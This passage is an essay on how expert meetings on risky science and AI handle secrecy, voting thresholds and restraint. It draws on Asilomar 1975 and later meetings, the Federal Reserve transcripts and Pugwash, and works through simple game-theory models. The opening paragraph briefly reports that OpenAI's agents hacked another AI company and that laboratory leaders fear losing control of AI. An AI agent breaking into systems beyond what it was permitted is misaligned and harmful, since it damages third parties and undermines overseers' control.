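Pariser heard similar admissions. The leader of one AI laboratory had become substantially more worried about losing control of AI after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A friend of Pariser's at a major laboratory had just listened to a rival's plan for keeping AI under control and found it much the same as their own. The friend said both plans covered the next 14 months and "nobody has a reasonable plan after that".

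Remarks like these are the best argument for keeping meetings confidential. An employee who said the same thing on the record would embarrass the employer and might be punished for it. In a closed meeting, rival companies can compare their doubts without giving each other material for an attack, and people who have defended a position in public can try out a different one.

But readers of Newton's report cannot tell whether three speakers raised the idea or ten, or whether any of them ran a laboratory. The speakers seemed to Newton to agree, but they gave so few details that he had to look for clues in what named executives had said elsewhere. Anonymous remarks cannot set a research norm on their own, because if a speaker later opposes a limit, nobody outside the meeting can point out the change.

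Agreement reached in private is also hard to interpret, even when everyone signs. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) gives a simple model of why. In the model, each expert on a committee cares about making the right decision and looking competent. Competent members see the situation correctly, incompetent members' opinions carry no information, and nobody knows for certain which kind they are. Two competent members would always agree, so open disagreement reveals to the public that at least one member is incompetent. Once the committee has decided, every member therefore gains by supporting the decision, including those who argued against it. Members who care enough about their reputations may even approve a project they consider unwise, if the public believes that only a united committee would approve it.

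Real experts can also disagree about values, which the model ignores. Still, people do hide disagreement in this way. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when the dissent rate was 40% in the justices' private conference votes and 9% in their official decisions.

### The Federal Reserve opens its transcripts

The best natural experiment on these arguments comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes.

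In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts of its meetings had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, each after a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned that members would stop testing half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could now compare what the same people said when they expected privacy and when they expected publication.

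Meade read the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member agreed with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. Voting members voiced disagreement 11.8% of the time but dissented 7.5% of the time in official votes. Meade's original article put voiced disagreement at 28%, a figure Meade later corrected, so the gap between speech and vote is much smaller than it first seemed. The comparison is rough, because the official vote covered both the interest rate and the committee's signal about its next move.

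Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these data to test whether people with careers to protect disagree less when outsiders can read the debate. They found that members became more reluctant to dissent after 1993. In a tally of the same data by Swank and colleagues, voting members disagreed with Greenspan aloud in 48 of 325 cases (15%) in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, and in 27 of 320 (8%) in the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997.

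Swank and colleagues suspected that members were still arguing elsewhere. Spoken disagreement fell from 17 cases to 5 among the governors, who work together in Washington, but only from 31 to 22 among the regional presidents. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, wrote that Greenspan visited the governors privately before meetings. Later Greenspan used the board's Monday meeting instead, where the governors questioned one another freely. The next day's formal meeting consisted of "prepackaged presentations". Greenspan had predicted in 1993 that publication would have this effect. The longer voting record is also consistent with this explanation. Based on figures in Calomiris (2020), governors cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only 4 of the 76 between 1994 and 2013.

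Publication may not explain all of this. Official dissents fell even faster than spoken ones, from 35 to 13, although the Federal Reserve had published members' votes before 1993 too. Something else, such as Greenspan's growing authority, may have made the committee more harmonious. Swank and colleagues checked whether interest-rate decisions had simply become easier, and by their measure they had not. The committee departed from the course it had signalled at eight meetings in the later period, compared with five in the earlier one.

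### Better preparation, less debate

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to separate the effect of publication from such background changes. They divided each meeting into two parts. In the first, members gave their views of the economy, which they had had weeks to prepare. In the second, members responded to Greenspan's proposal, with much less chance to prepare. The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, an algorithm that groups words into themes (here 40) and estimates how much of each person's speech belongs to each.

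After 1993 the policy debate became more formal. The average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke 30% more words. Part of this may be an artefact, because Federal Reserve staff began to edit the transcripts lightly and may have removed short interjections.

So Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of them, and publication should therefore affect them more, whereas a recession or a change in editing affects everyone at the table. For each measure of speech, *y*, they estimated:

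*y* = member + meeting + *η* × experience + *φ* × (published × experience) + error

The "member" and "meeting" terms control for each person's usual habits and the particular circumstances of each meeting. Experience is the number of years a person has worked in the Federal Reserve system, and "published" is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The coefficient *φ* measures how much publication changed the effect of experience.

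Hansen and colleagues measured how newcomers' behaviour shifted relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years of experience, and expressed each shift as a percentage of the average before publication. In the prepared part of the meeting, newcomers used 48% more numbers and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they had done more homework. In the policy debate they made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions. They kept to a narrower set of topics and became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan.

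Yet the newcomers also became more influential. The topics they raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, discussed at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

Two checks support the findings. When Hansen and colleagues pretended that the change had happened in October 1990, almost all the effects disappeared. When they left out the governors, the main results grew stronger, so private talks in Washington cannot be the whole explanation. The result on dissent is weaker. It relies on a probability of disagreement they estimated from the topics each member discussed. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of who disagreed, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. Their measure of influence tracks which subjects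 people took up, so it cannot show whether the committee set interest rates any better.

Unlike an invitational meeting, the committee has legal power and a dominant chairman. It also meets eight times a year, so a member who keeps quiet at one meeting can speak at the next. Guests at a three-day conference have one chance to speak and usually don't have to decide anything. They can also stay away if the terms worry them. The Federal Reserve replaced expected secrecy with publication after five years, but it never let reporters into the room. Reporters who could publish that evening would probably inhibit people more.

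Publicity improved what people had prepared but damaged the exchange that followed, and that result still seems likely to carry over. That is a reason to post the talks and keep some of the discussion private, roughly as the organisers did in Puerto Rico. If a convener opens every session to the public, participants will probably save their real arguments for private conversations, such as over dinner.

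### Pugwash, 1957

Some people could hardly have talked at all without privacy. In July 1957, 22 people from ten countries, nearly all of them scientists, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Three came from the Soviet Union and seven from the United States. All attended as individuals, in response to a 1955 appeal by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein.

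An American who agreed with a Soviet colleague in public risked suspicion at home, and a Soviet scientist who departed from the official line risked worse. Keeping out the press protected the Soviets less, because they needed official permission to travel and their government expected to hear about the talks. This limited what they could say, but it also meant that a good argument might reach the Kremlin. An AI researcher whose manager is in the room is in a similar position, since the Chatham House Rule hides a speaker's name only from people outside.

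The meeting grew into a long series of conferences, and in 1995 the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Admirers credit it with a part in several treaties. Some evidence suggests that it contributed to the 1963 test ban. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, unmanned stations to detect underground nuclear tests. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few of them on Soviet territory. But the governments could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed still allowed underground tests, so it did not need the stations.

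The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is a similar case. American scientists argued at a Pugwash conference in 1964 that such defences would only make each side build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected that reasoning when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but his government accepted limits five years later. Private conversations among scientists may have helped to change Soviet minds, but so may official negotiations and the cost of the defences. These influences are hard to separate without a public record. The lack of a record also made it easier to suspect the conferences. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed them as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda.

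### Harvard, 2016

On 10 May 2016, well over a hundred scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs met at Harvard Medical School to discuss synthesising a human genome, which means making all of its DNA chemically. The organisers, who included the geneticist George Church, told participants not to contact journalists or post on Twitter. Church explained that they had submitted a paper on the project to a journal and could not discuss it publicly before publication.

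Drew Endy, who later helped to organise the 2025 Asilomar anniversary, declined his invitation. He and the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth published an essay arguing that such a plan first needed open discussion, including of whether anyone should carry it out. Within days newspapers were reporting on a private meeting about manufacturing human genomes and raising the prospect of children without biological parents. The organisers said they wanted to work only with cells, but they had not yet published anything readers could check.

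*Science* published the proposal on 2 June. The project's leaders hoped to raise $100 million that year but did not, and in 2018 they settled on a narrower first goal, human cells that resist viruses. Secrecy was only one of their problems. DNA synthesis was expensive, and the NIH did not think the time was right for a project on that scale. But the meeting's terms let critics object without taking a position on the science, and kept the organisers from being the first to explain the project.

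Privacy at Pugwash protected people who could have suffered for speaking, while at Harvard it mainly protected a forthcoming paper. A milder restriction would have been enough for that. Science journalists routinely agree to hold a story until a journal publishes the research, and the Harvard organisers could have invited some on that condition, much as Berg's committee had in 1975.

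## How a meeting reaches agreement, and what kind of text results

The way a meeting adopts its text affects how well the text reflects what participants agreed to. At Asilomar in 1975, participants voted by a show of hands for a draft that the organisers had finished overnight. In 2017 the organisers kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported. In 2025 a statement needed support from about 30 of 300 people, and in April 2026 a conference secretariat adopted a set of principles itself. Each method also made some kinds of wording easier to pass than others.

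### Four days in February 1975

Berg and his fellow organisers came to Asilomar without a voting procedure. According to Fredrickson, Berg admitted on the first morning that they were neither prepared for reaching a decision nor experienced in it. They did have three working groups, each supposed to bring a written draft.

The group on plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), chaired by Richard Novick, had been working since November and brought a long analysis that sorted experiments by hazard and recommended how to design and monitor them. The group on animal viruses, chaired by Aaron Shatkin, had misunderstood the schedule. Its members learned that their report was due only on Sunday night, the night before the conference opened, and started writing it after dinner. Donald Brown's group covered DNA from organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants. Because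 Novick's group had prepared so thoroughly, people argued about its scheme first and hardest.

Novick presented his group's report on Tuesday morning. It was very cautious, and so detailed that the audience could not absorb it. Joshua Lederberg said he was afraid of its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Ephraim Anderson embarrassed the group about its inexperience with epidemics, then criticised the report's grammar. James Watson then called for an end to the moratorium, without the kind of categorical restrictions Novick's group wanted. Maxine Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he had helped to launch the moratorium.

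After this clash the organisers could not put the plasmid report to a vote as it stood. They reworked its structure but kept the idea of matching precautions to the estimated hazard. The argument had also shown them that some people objected to particular rules, while Watson objected to having categorical rules at all.

Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge molecular biologist and one of the organisers, did the most to isolate Watson's position. He asked whether anyone believed that the work, at least with bacteria, could be done with "absolutely no hazard". Anyone who wanted to resume without safeguards now had to defend that claim, which few biologists would make. That afternoon Brenner led a session on biological containment, the use of weakened organisms.

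This changed what people were bargaining over. While they discussed only physical barriers, more safety meant a more expensive laboratory, and few universities had one. A weakened host was another way to make experiments safer, so a researcher without a sealed laboratory might still be able to work. Specialists in a phage called lambda thought Novick's group had focused too much on crippled plasmids. They worked late that night and by morning had written a design for a safer phage. Berg and colleagues later cited the nearly unanimous result as a sign that such unscheduled workshops had been useful.

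Shatkin reported for the virus group on Tuesday evening. Six of its seven members had signed a page recommending that most experiments proceed under existing guidelines. In a minority report on the second page, Andrew Lewis argued that researchers should insert animal-virus DNA only in moderate-risk facilities, and only after someone had developed vectors (the plasmids or phages that carry foreign DNA) that were safe at least in theory.

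Eight people signed the next day's amended report, which added biological containment, and nobody dissented. Lewis's page was probably not the only cause of the change, since Brenner's session had made biological containment popular with everyone. But a written version of the stricter position already existed when people changed their minds.

On Wednesday afternoon Brown's group proposed three main levels of hazard, with subclasses and a complicated set of containment conditions. It put every "shotgun" experiment in the highest class. In these experiments, researchers insert pieces of an organism's whole genome without first selecting them. The proposal dismayed people who would need one of the few high-containment laboratories. The group had little evidence about the risk because it wanted to restrict the experiments that could have shown how great the risk was.

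The lawyers spoke that evening. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin gave an alarming talk about the courts, covering negligence and strict liability, which can make people owe damages even if they were careful. He also casually suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over the rules for their research.

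Dworkin's talk changed what scientists could expect if they failed to agree, though it didn't make any particular containment level more or less sensible. Until then, a scientist who disliked the drafts might have assumed that without an agreement everyone would go back to work. After the talk, lawsuits and labour inspections seemed more likely. Fredrickson writes that the scientists resolved to close ranks, and that the organisers realised that what they wrote that night had to be definitive.

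### The last morning

When the session opened at 8:30 on Thursday, each participant had a copy of the organisers' six-section provisional statement. Berg had to finish by noon. When someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, Berg said he preferred a more informal way of finding consensus. Brenner then proposed testing a single sentence, "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and hands went up all over the chapel.

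The sentence suited its purpose because it offered most people an end to the moratorium and the cautious ones their safeguards, while leaving the word "appropriate" undefined. Berg could then declare general agreement that some experiments should go ahead and others should not. The trouble started when the discussion turned to actual levels of containment. People tried to amend the definitions of hazard from the floor, and Berg allowed a poll whenever he thought one might help. Someone shouted that his working group's careful statement had "been prostituted".

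When the first lunch bell rang, Berg asked everyone who favoured the text as a provisional statement to raise a hand. Stanley Cohen, a member of the plasmid group, protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Berg then asked who was opposed. One participant, Richard Roberts, counted about four hands, and Philippe Kourilsky remembered four or five. Fredrickson's sources identify five opponents: Lederberg, Watson, Cohen, Kourilsky and Waclaw Szybalski. Five would be less than 4% of the 134 participants who were not journalists, if all of them were still present. The surviving accounts do not record how many people abstained.

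The show of hands overstated how many people were persuaded. Anderson, who remained a severe critic of the conference, told Fredrickson in 1990 that he had voted yes "because I hadn't had time to consider all the issues" and so could not be completely negative. His yes meant only that the matter should stay open. Cohen's protest suggests that some opponents may have disliked the procedure more than the rules.

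The participants also did not vote on the final wording. They agreed that the organisers would redraft the statement to reflect the morning's votes and any later written comments. The organisers dropped the draft's fifth section because nobody had discussed it and it applied mainly to American institutions. That section apparently dealt with checking compliance, since Berg and colleagues instead outlined a monitoring system in a separate appendix. The participants had therefore agreed on what researchers should do but not on who would check that they did it. The NIH's new committee adopted the provisional version as interim rules the day after the conference. The National Academy of Sciences then reviewed the text before it was published in June.

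Berg's control over the procedure helped produce an agreement. He decided when to poll and when to declare consensus, and his committee controlled the wording before and after the vote. A formal process with a ballot on every paragraph would have been fairer to Cohen, but it almost certainly would not have finished by lunch.

### Principles by survey, 2017

The organisers of the 2017 AI conference at Asilomar were under no such pressure, because no moratorium depended on their decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they began by reading existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of opinions on how to manage it. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. Before the meeting, they surveyed the attendees for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily.

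At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and wrote detailed comments. They produced several new principles and, in some cases, competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all attendees about each version. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

This procedure was better than Berg's in several ways. People saw the wording before they judged it, as Cohen had asked. They could compare versions, and a survey form is probably easier to answer candidly than a show of hands in front of colleagues. But proposals that fell short disappeared, and the institute's account leaves out which ones failed and by how much. The survey also measured support for each principle separately, which is weak evidence of support for the whole list.

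### What 90% support for each item adds up to

Suppose that 100 people vote on 23 principles, and each principle gets exactly 90 votes. Each then has ten people who do not support it, which makes 230 refusals in all. That is more than enough for every one of the 100 people to have refused at least one principle. It is therefore possible that nobody supports the whole list. (Ten principles would be enough for this, since ten refusals on each make 100.)

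At the other extreme, the same ten people might refuse every item, and the other 90 would support the whole list. The survey results are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 90% of people supporting the whole list.

If a person's view of one principle said nothing about their view of the next, the share supporting all 23 would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 23 times:

0.9²³ ≈ 0.089, or about 9%

Real opinions are seldom independent like this, because people who like the general project tend to like most of the list. Suppose 80 of the 100 are enthusiasts, who each have a 98% chance of supporting any given principle, and 20 are sceptics, who each have a 58% chance. Average support is still 90%, because 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90. Almost no sceptic will accept all 23 principles, but each enthusiast has a 0.98²³, or about 63%, chance of doing so. About half of the group then supports the full list.

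| Assumption about who refuses | Share supporting all 23 principles |
|---|---|
| The same ten people refuse every principle | 90% |
| 80 enthusiasts and 20 sceptics, as above | About 50% |
| Each refusal is independent of the others | About 9% |
| Refusals spread over as many people as possible | 0% |

Each principle had at least 90% support, and some may have had nearly unanimous support, so the share of people who supported all of them was probably well above 9%. But to guarantee that a majority supports every item on a 23-item list, each item would need nearly 98% support. Adding a survey question about whether people accepted the list as a whole would have been simpler.

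Berg did ask that question in 1975. A vote on the whole text has the opposite weakness, because a person may accept three rules they dislike to get the one they want. Such a vote shows that the package was acceptable but not which parts people believed in.

### Why a high threshold favours vague wording

Two invented principles show how the threshold affects drafting. One is vague: "Laboratories should take appropriate care before releasing powerful AI systems." The other is binding: "No laboratory will release an AI system more capable than its last one until an outside examiner has tested it for 30 days and published the results."

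Almost anyone can support the vague version, that laboratories should take appropriate care. A person who thinks a week of internal testing is plenty will agree to it, and so will a person who wants to ban such systems. In a meeting of 100 participants, 97 might say yes.

The binding version contains four details that people can object to: which systems it covers, who tests them, for how long, and whether the results become public. A detail can draw objections from both sides, since some people find 30 days of testing too long and others find it too short. If each detail loses the votes of eight different people, 68 votes out of 100 remain. Both versions would pass under majority rule, but only the vague one reaches 90%. To get the binding version past 90%, the drafters have to remove three of the four details. It then passes with 92 votes but forbids much less.

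Something like this seems to have happened with one of the real principles, which said that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with it as a scientist but that it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from problems such as job losses. Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory, interpreted it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. Both men signed. The principle begins with a statement that there is no consensus on the subject, which may be why it could get more than 90% support.

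High thresholds for agreement are useful because a norm without a law behind it needs wide support to work. If a third of the participants reject a binding rule, many of them will probably break it, and a rule with 68% support may restrain only those who were willing to hold back anyway.

The 1975 conference also shows that specific rules can win wide support. Its participants accepted detailed laboratory restrictions with very few votes against, largely because a failed vote would have left researchers facing a moratorium with no agreed end, and possibly the regulators the lawyers had described. That gave them good reason to put up with details they disliked. In 2017 nobody lost anything when a specific principle failed to reach 90%, so nobody had a reason to compromise on it. An organiser who wants precise wording therefore probably needs a deadline or default that leaves participants worse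 off if they don't agree.

### Twenty-seven entreaties

The organisers of the 2025 anniversary meeting gave up on producing one agreed text. Cobb recalls that it soon became clear that participants could not agree even on one position paper for each of the five themes, so they produced nearly 30 outline statements instead. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes three months of drafting, revision and endorsement after the meeting. According to Rice Magazine, a text needed at least 30 participants who agreed to be named as authors or endorsers to reach the 10% threshold.

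The threshold eliminated very few drafts, since 27 of nearly 30 passed. Together the 27 texts needed at least 810 endorsements, an average of between two and three per participant. A participant could meet that average by endorsing only a few texts on subjects close to their own work.

A threshold this low also allows contradictory texts. In a group of 300, ten separate sets of 30 people could each endorse a statement that the other nine sets reject, and the organisers would publish all ten. Under a majority rule, two opposing statements can both pass only if some people vote for both. From an entreaty's publication, a reader can therefore infer only that about 30 informed people thought it worth considering. The other 270 may have disagreed with it or never read it.

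According to Cobb, the organisers called the texts "entreaties", avoiding "declaration" and "statement", so that people could support a text without agreeing with every detail. The results varied widely. One entreaty lays out a framework for judging the risks of releasing engineered organisms, and another condemns biological weapons. *On Trust* (Kong, 2025) reflects on the hopes and doubts participants brought with them. *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) uses video to present a statement from a workshop on Indigenous biotechnologies.

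Because authors needed the support of only 30 people, they were not under pressure to be vague, but they also gave up the claim to speak for the whole meeting. The entreaty on AI and biotechnology is quite specific. It proposes "data access levels" for AI models, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and screening that could catch new kinds of dangerous molecules. Rice University reports that the working group on data access had discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers had left out viruses that infect humans, but within a month of publication a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

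### A text adopted by its secretariat

A synthesis written after the meeting does not require participants to agree. In November 2025, seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar to discuss neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The neuroscientist Sergiu Pasca and the legal scholar Hank Greely convened the meeting, according to the Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026). The full report, published by Stanford University (2026), summarises recorded talks and the working groups' written output. The participants listed what an international system of guidance would have to do, such as watching for new capabilities and regularly bringing the interested parties together, but they did not try to settle the questions they discussed.

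The organisers of a conference on AI in nuclear and biological security, held at Asilomar on 8 and 9 April 2026, wanted something firmer. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles, which the secretariat adopted in its own name rather than by a vote of the participants. The text opens with "We, the Secretariat, adopt" and describes the principles as based on deliberations among more than 100 experts.

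This is an efficient way to get a coherent document. The headings of all seven principles use the word "must", and such firm wording might not have passed a survey with a 90% threshold. One principle would require that civilian and military authorities be able to audit the data and logic of any AI system that supports nuclear decisions. This rule is specific enough that someone could break it, although outsiders would rarely find out because such systems are secret.

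The drawback is that a reader cannot tell how many of the experts agree. The participants included people from the AI industry, and one principle is that developers should assess dangerous capabilities before release and accept stronger oversight as the risks grow. Knowing whether the developers who attended accept this would be very useful, but the phrase "On the basis of deliberations" would be true whether they all accepted it or argued against it. Berke and colleagues present the text as the first statement of a continuing process and as open to refinement, so a later meeting could put the principles to a vote.

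### Promising and asking

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, used speech act theory in her Making Science Public post to contrast the commitments of 1975 with the requests of 2025. The philosopher J. L. Austin began to develop the theory in the 1950s from the observation that people often do things by speaking. John Searle later sorted such acts into types. In a commissive, such as a promise, speakers commit themselves to doing something. In a directive, such as an order or a plea, they try to get someone else to do something. In a declaration, a person with the right authority changes a fact by saying so, as when an official pronounces a couple married.

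In these terms, Nerlich classifies the 1975 statement as a commissive and the entreaties as directives. She argues that when the NIH turned the statement into guidelines in 1976, it performed something close to a declaration, because it had the authority to bind the whole field.

The wording of 1975 does not fit this scheme very well. The published statement mostly says which experiments should go ahead and under what conditions, and it urges individual scientists to use the proposals as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes. By Searle's definitions, those are directives. "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards" is not a promise by anyone. Roy Curtiss's pledge to his colleagues in August 1974 was a commissive: "I personally pledge to cease Type I experiments" (experiments to construct certain new bacterial plasmids).

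The July 1974 letter combined a promise by its signers with a request to everyone else to "join with the members of this committee in voluntarily deferring" certain experiments. An early version gave an impression of self-sacrifice by the signers. After comparing the drafts, Fredrickson concluded that the National Academy's reviewers had helped to turn it into a call to all scientists.

Still, Nerlich has identified something important that the grammar doesn't show. Most of the people who raised their hands in 1975 did this research or expected to, so when they said what researchers should do, they were talking about themselves. Anyone who voted for the restrictions and then ignored them would have had to face colleagues who had seen the vote. *CRISPR as agent* supports this reading. It counts nine uses of "construct", "create" and related words in the published statement, and notes that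 the statement describes scientists as the ones who construct the new molecules and organisms.

The 2026 principles, by contrast, often have AI as the grammatical subject, as in the demand that AI protect human survival. No AI system took part in the conference or agreed to do anything. The people who would have to act are mainly officials in nuclear-armed states and managers at AI companies, and the secretariat cannot make promises for them.

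The more detailed entreaties contain something a regulator could ratify. A funding agency could make the data access levels a condition of its grants now, whether or not the people who proposed them had promised to follow them. The agency needs a precise description of what to do, and a reflection on trust would give it much less to use. A promise by the people who do the work matters more before any regulator acts, because until then nothing else restrains them.

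### The case for publishing disagreement

In *Responsible biotechnology*, published in Trends in Biotechnology in August 2026, Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt analysed the entreaties. According to Making Science Public, they sorted the 27 texts into six groups (regulation, governance, release, data, research and community) and tried hard to reconcile positions that do not obviously agree. Where they could not, they accepted the disagreement. Nerlich applauds this, and suggests that presenting many voices may be more honest than claiming a consensus that might never have existed.

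Evidence from the earlier meetings supports that point. Anderson's yes in 1975 and Weld's signature in 2017 both hid doubts that a later reader would have wanted to know about. Berg and colleagues reported that the draft had provoked "contrary views", especially about how to assess the risks, but did not explain who held them or why. A regulator who knew that experts agreed on the need for containment but disagreed about how to rank the hazards could have treated the need for containment as settled and reviewed the ranking early.

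Publishing disagreement also has drawbacks. Nerlich herself warns that a chorus is much harder to hold to account than a group with one position. Two of the entreaties were about using biotechnology in conservation, including attempts to revive extinct animals. According to Cobb, both set out the arguments on each side and expressed hope that people might overcome their differences by working together. This describes the dispute fairly but gives no guidance to a researcher deciding whether to start an experiment. People who oppose any rule can also cite a published disagreement as proof that it is too early for one.

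*Living constitutions* (2026), which concerns the written principles that developers use to guide an AI model, proposes a more disciplined method. Drafters mark each provision as settled or contested. A provision counts as contested only if people still disagree in good faith after deliberation, and more information would not resolve the disagreement. The drafters then print a main version with one or more minority versions beside it, and record who proposed each, on what grounds and at what stage. Later drafters can start from a minority version.

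For laboratory rules, the proposal would need to stop giving the minority version the same standing as the main one, because that would let a researcher choose whichever was less strict. Appeal courts handle this better, because the majority's ruling applies to everyone and the dissent stays on record for a later court to take up.

In 1975, the virus working group at Asilomar put its recommendation on one page of its report and Lewis's objection on the next. The meeting's proceedings were not published, so readers of the final statement would not have known about the objection. When Fredrickson wrote his history about fifteen years later, he got his copies of the working groups' reports from Lewis.

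## Why researchers hold back, and what happens when one does not

After a meeting, participants cannot see what happens in one another's laboratories, so each has to guess whether the others will keep to the agreement. Each also knows roughly what they would gain by going ahead while the others wait. Mistrust and temptation can each break an agreement, but they need different remedies, as a simple game shows.

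### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories can each wait or proceed with a kind of experiment that might be dangerous. Each outcome gives a laboratory a score that combines credit, money and safety. If both wait, each gets 4, because neither has an accident or falls behind. If both proceed, each gets 2. A laboratory that waits while its rival proceeds gets 0, because it loses the discovery and still faces the danger.

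| This laboratory | Rival waits | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 4 | 0 |
| Proceeds | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose that proceeding alone pays 3, and that the laboratory thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*. Its expected scores are:

Waiting: 4*p*

Proceeding: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Waiting is at least as good as proceeding when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3, where *p* is the chance that the other laboratory will wait. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both laboratories would like to wait, but each will proceed if it doubts the other. If each puts *p* at one half, waiting is worth 2 and proceeding 2.5, so both proceed and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both waited. A meeting can fix this by letting them hear each other's intentions. If each leaves thinking *p* is 80%, waiting is worth 3.2 and proceeding 2.8, so both wait without anyone threatening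 them.

If proceeding alone scores 5, the expected score for proceeding becomes 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* expected from waiting, whatever the probability. Assurance doesn't solve this problem, which is a prisoner's dilemma, because the laboratory does better by proceeding even if it is certain that its rival will wait.

Someone then has to penalize proceeding. If the expected penalty is *f*, waiting is at least as good as proceeding when *p* ≥ 2 − *f*. A penalty of 1 is enough only for a laboratory that is certain its rival will wait, and 1.5 is enough for one that thinks the odds are even. A penalty of 2 is enough whatever the laboratory expects its rival to do. These are expected penalties, so if inspectors catch one offender in four, the actual penalty must be four times as large.

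Researchers who break a norm set at a meeting can lose their colleagues' respect. This penalty is small, but it may be enough to deter them when the temptation is slight.

### Why small fields find it easier

If each laboratory in a field waits with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that all of them wait is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, in a field of 10, and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, in a field of 50. To match the field of 10, each of the 50 laboratories would have to wait with probability 0.996.

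The effect is worse if people anticipate it. Suppose a single defector spoils the benefit for everyone who waits, and the scores are those of the assurance game. Waiting then makes sense for a laboratory only if the probability that *all* the others will wait is at least 2/3. That probability is 0.83 in a field of 10 laboratories, so it makes sense to wait, but it falls to 0.37 in a field of 50, where even a laboratory that wants to wait should go ahead. The largest field in which waiting makes sense has 21 laboratories.

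Real laboratories don't make decisions independently, because they share funders and watch one another. The harm one defector can do also varies. If the danger is an organism that spreads by itself, one careless laboratory may be enough to cause an outbreak, but a minor competitor who ignores an agreement on commercial research may do little harm.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In June 1973 molecular biologists gathered in New Hampshire for a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told them how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. According to Fredrickson, two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the hazards. The chairs gave the subject about half an hour on the last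 morning. Those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to set up a study committee, and to publish the request.

Singer and Söll wrote in their letter, published in *Science* that September, that researchers might create hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They did not ask anyone to stop, so there was no agreement to break. But each reader learned that others in the field were also worried, which is useful in an assurance game.

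The request led the academy to turn to Paul Berg, who convened the one-day meeting at MIT in April 1974. Norton Zinder, a participant, said that if the group "had any guts at all" it would tell people not to do these experiments. In their July letter, Berg's group and four other signatories asked for a halt to two types of experiment. Type I experiments built new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. Type II experiments joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The letter asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria.

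Everyone appears to have observed the halt. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that laboratories around the world paused, officially or unofficially, and that David Baltimore put aside his own polio studies with the new technique. Even Watson, who soon called himself a "jackass" for signing, is not known to have broken the halt.

The halt was easy to observe. It lasted about seven months, and everybody knew that a meeting early in 1975 would review it. It covered only part of the field, and some of the signatories had already done work just outside it. Cohen and Boyer had put frog DNA into *E. coli*, a kind of experiment that researchers were asked only to weigh carefully. Berg's earlier restraint had not held him back much either. In 1971 he postponed putting genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, but he went on with the related experiment of putting bacterial genes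 into the virus. In 1972 that work produced the first hybrid DNA molecule that anyone had made.

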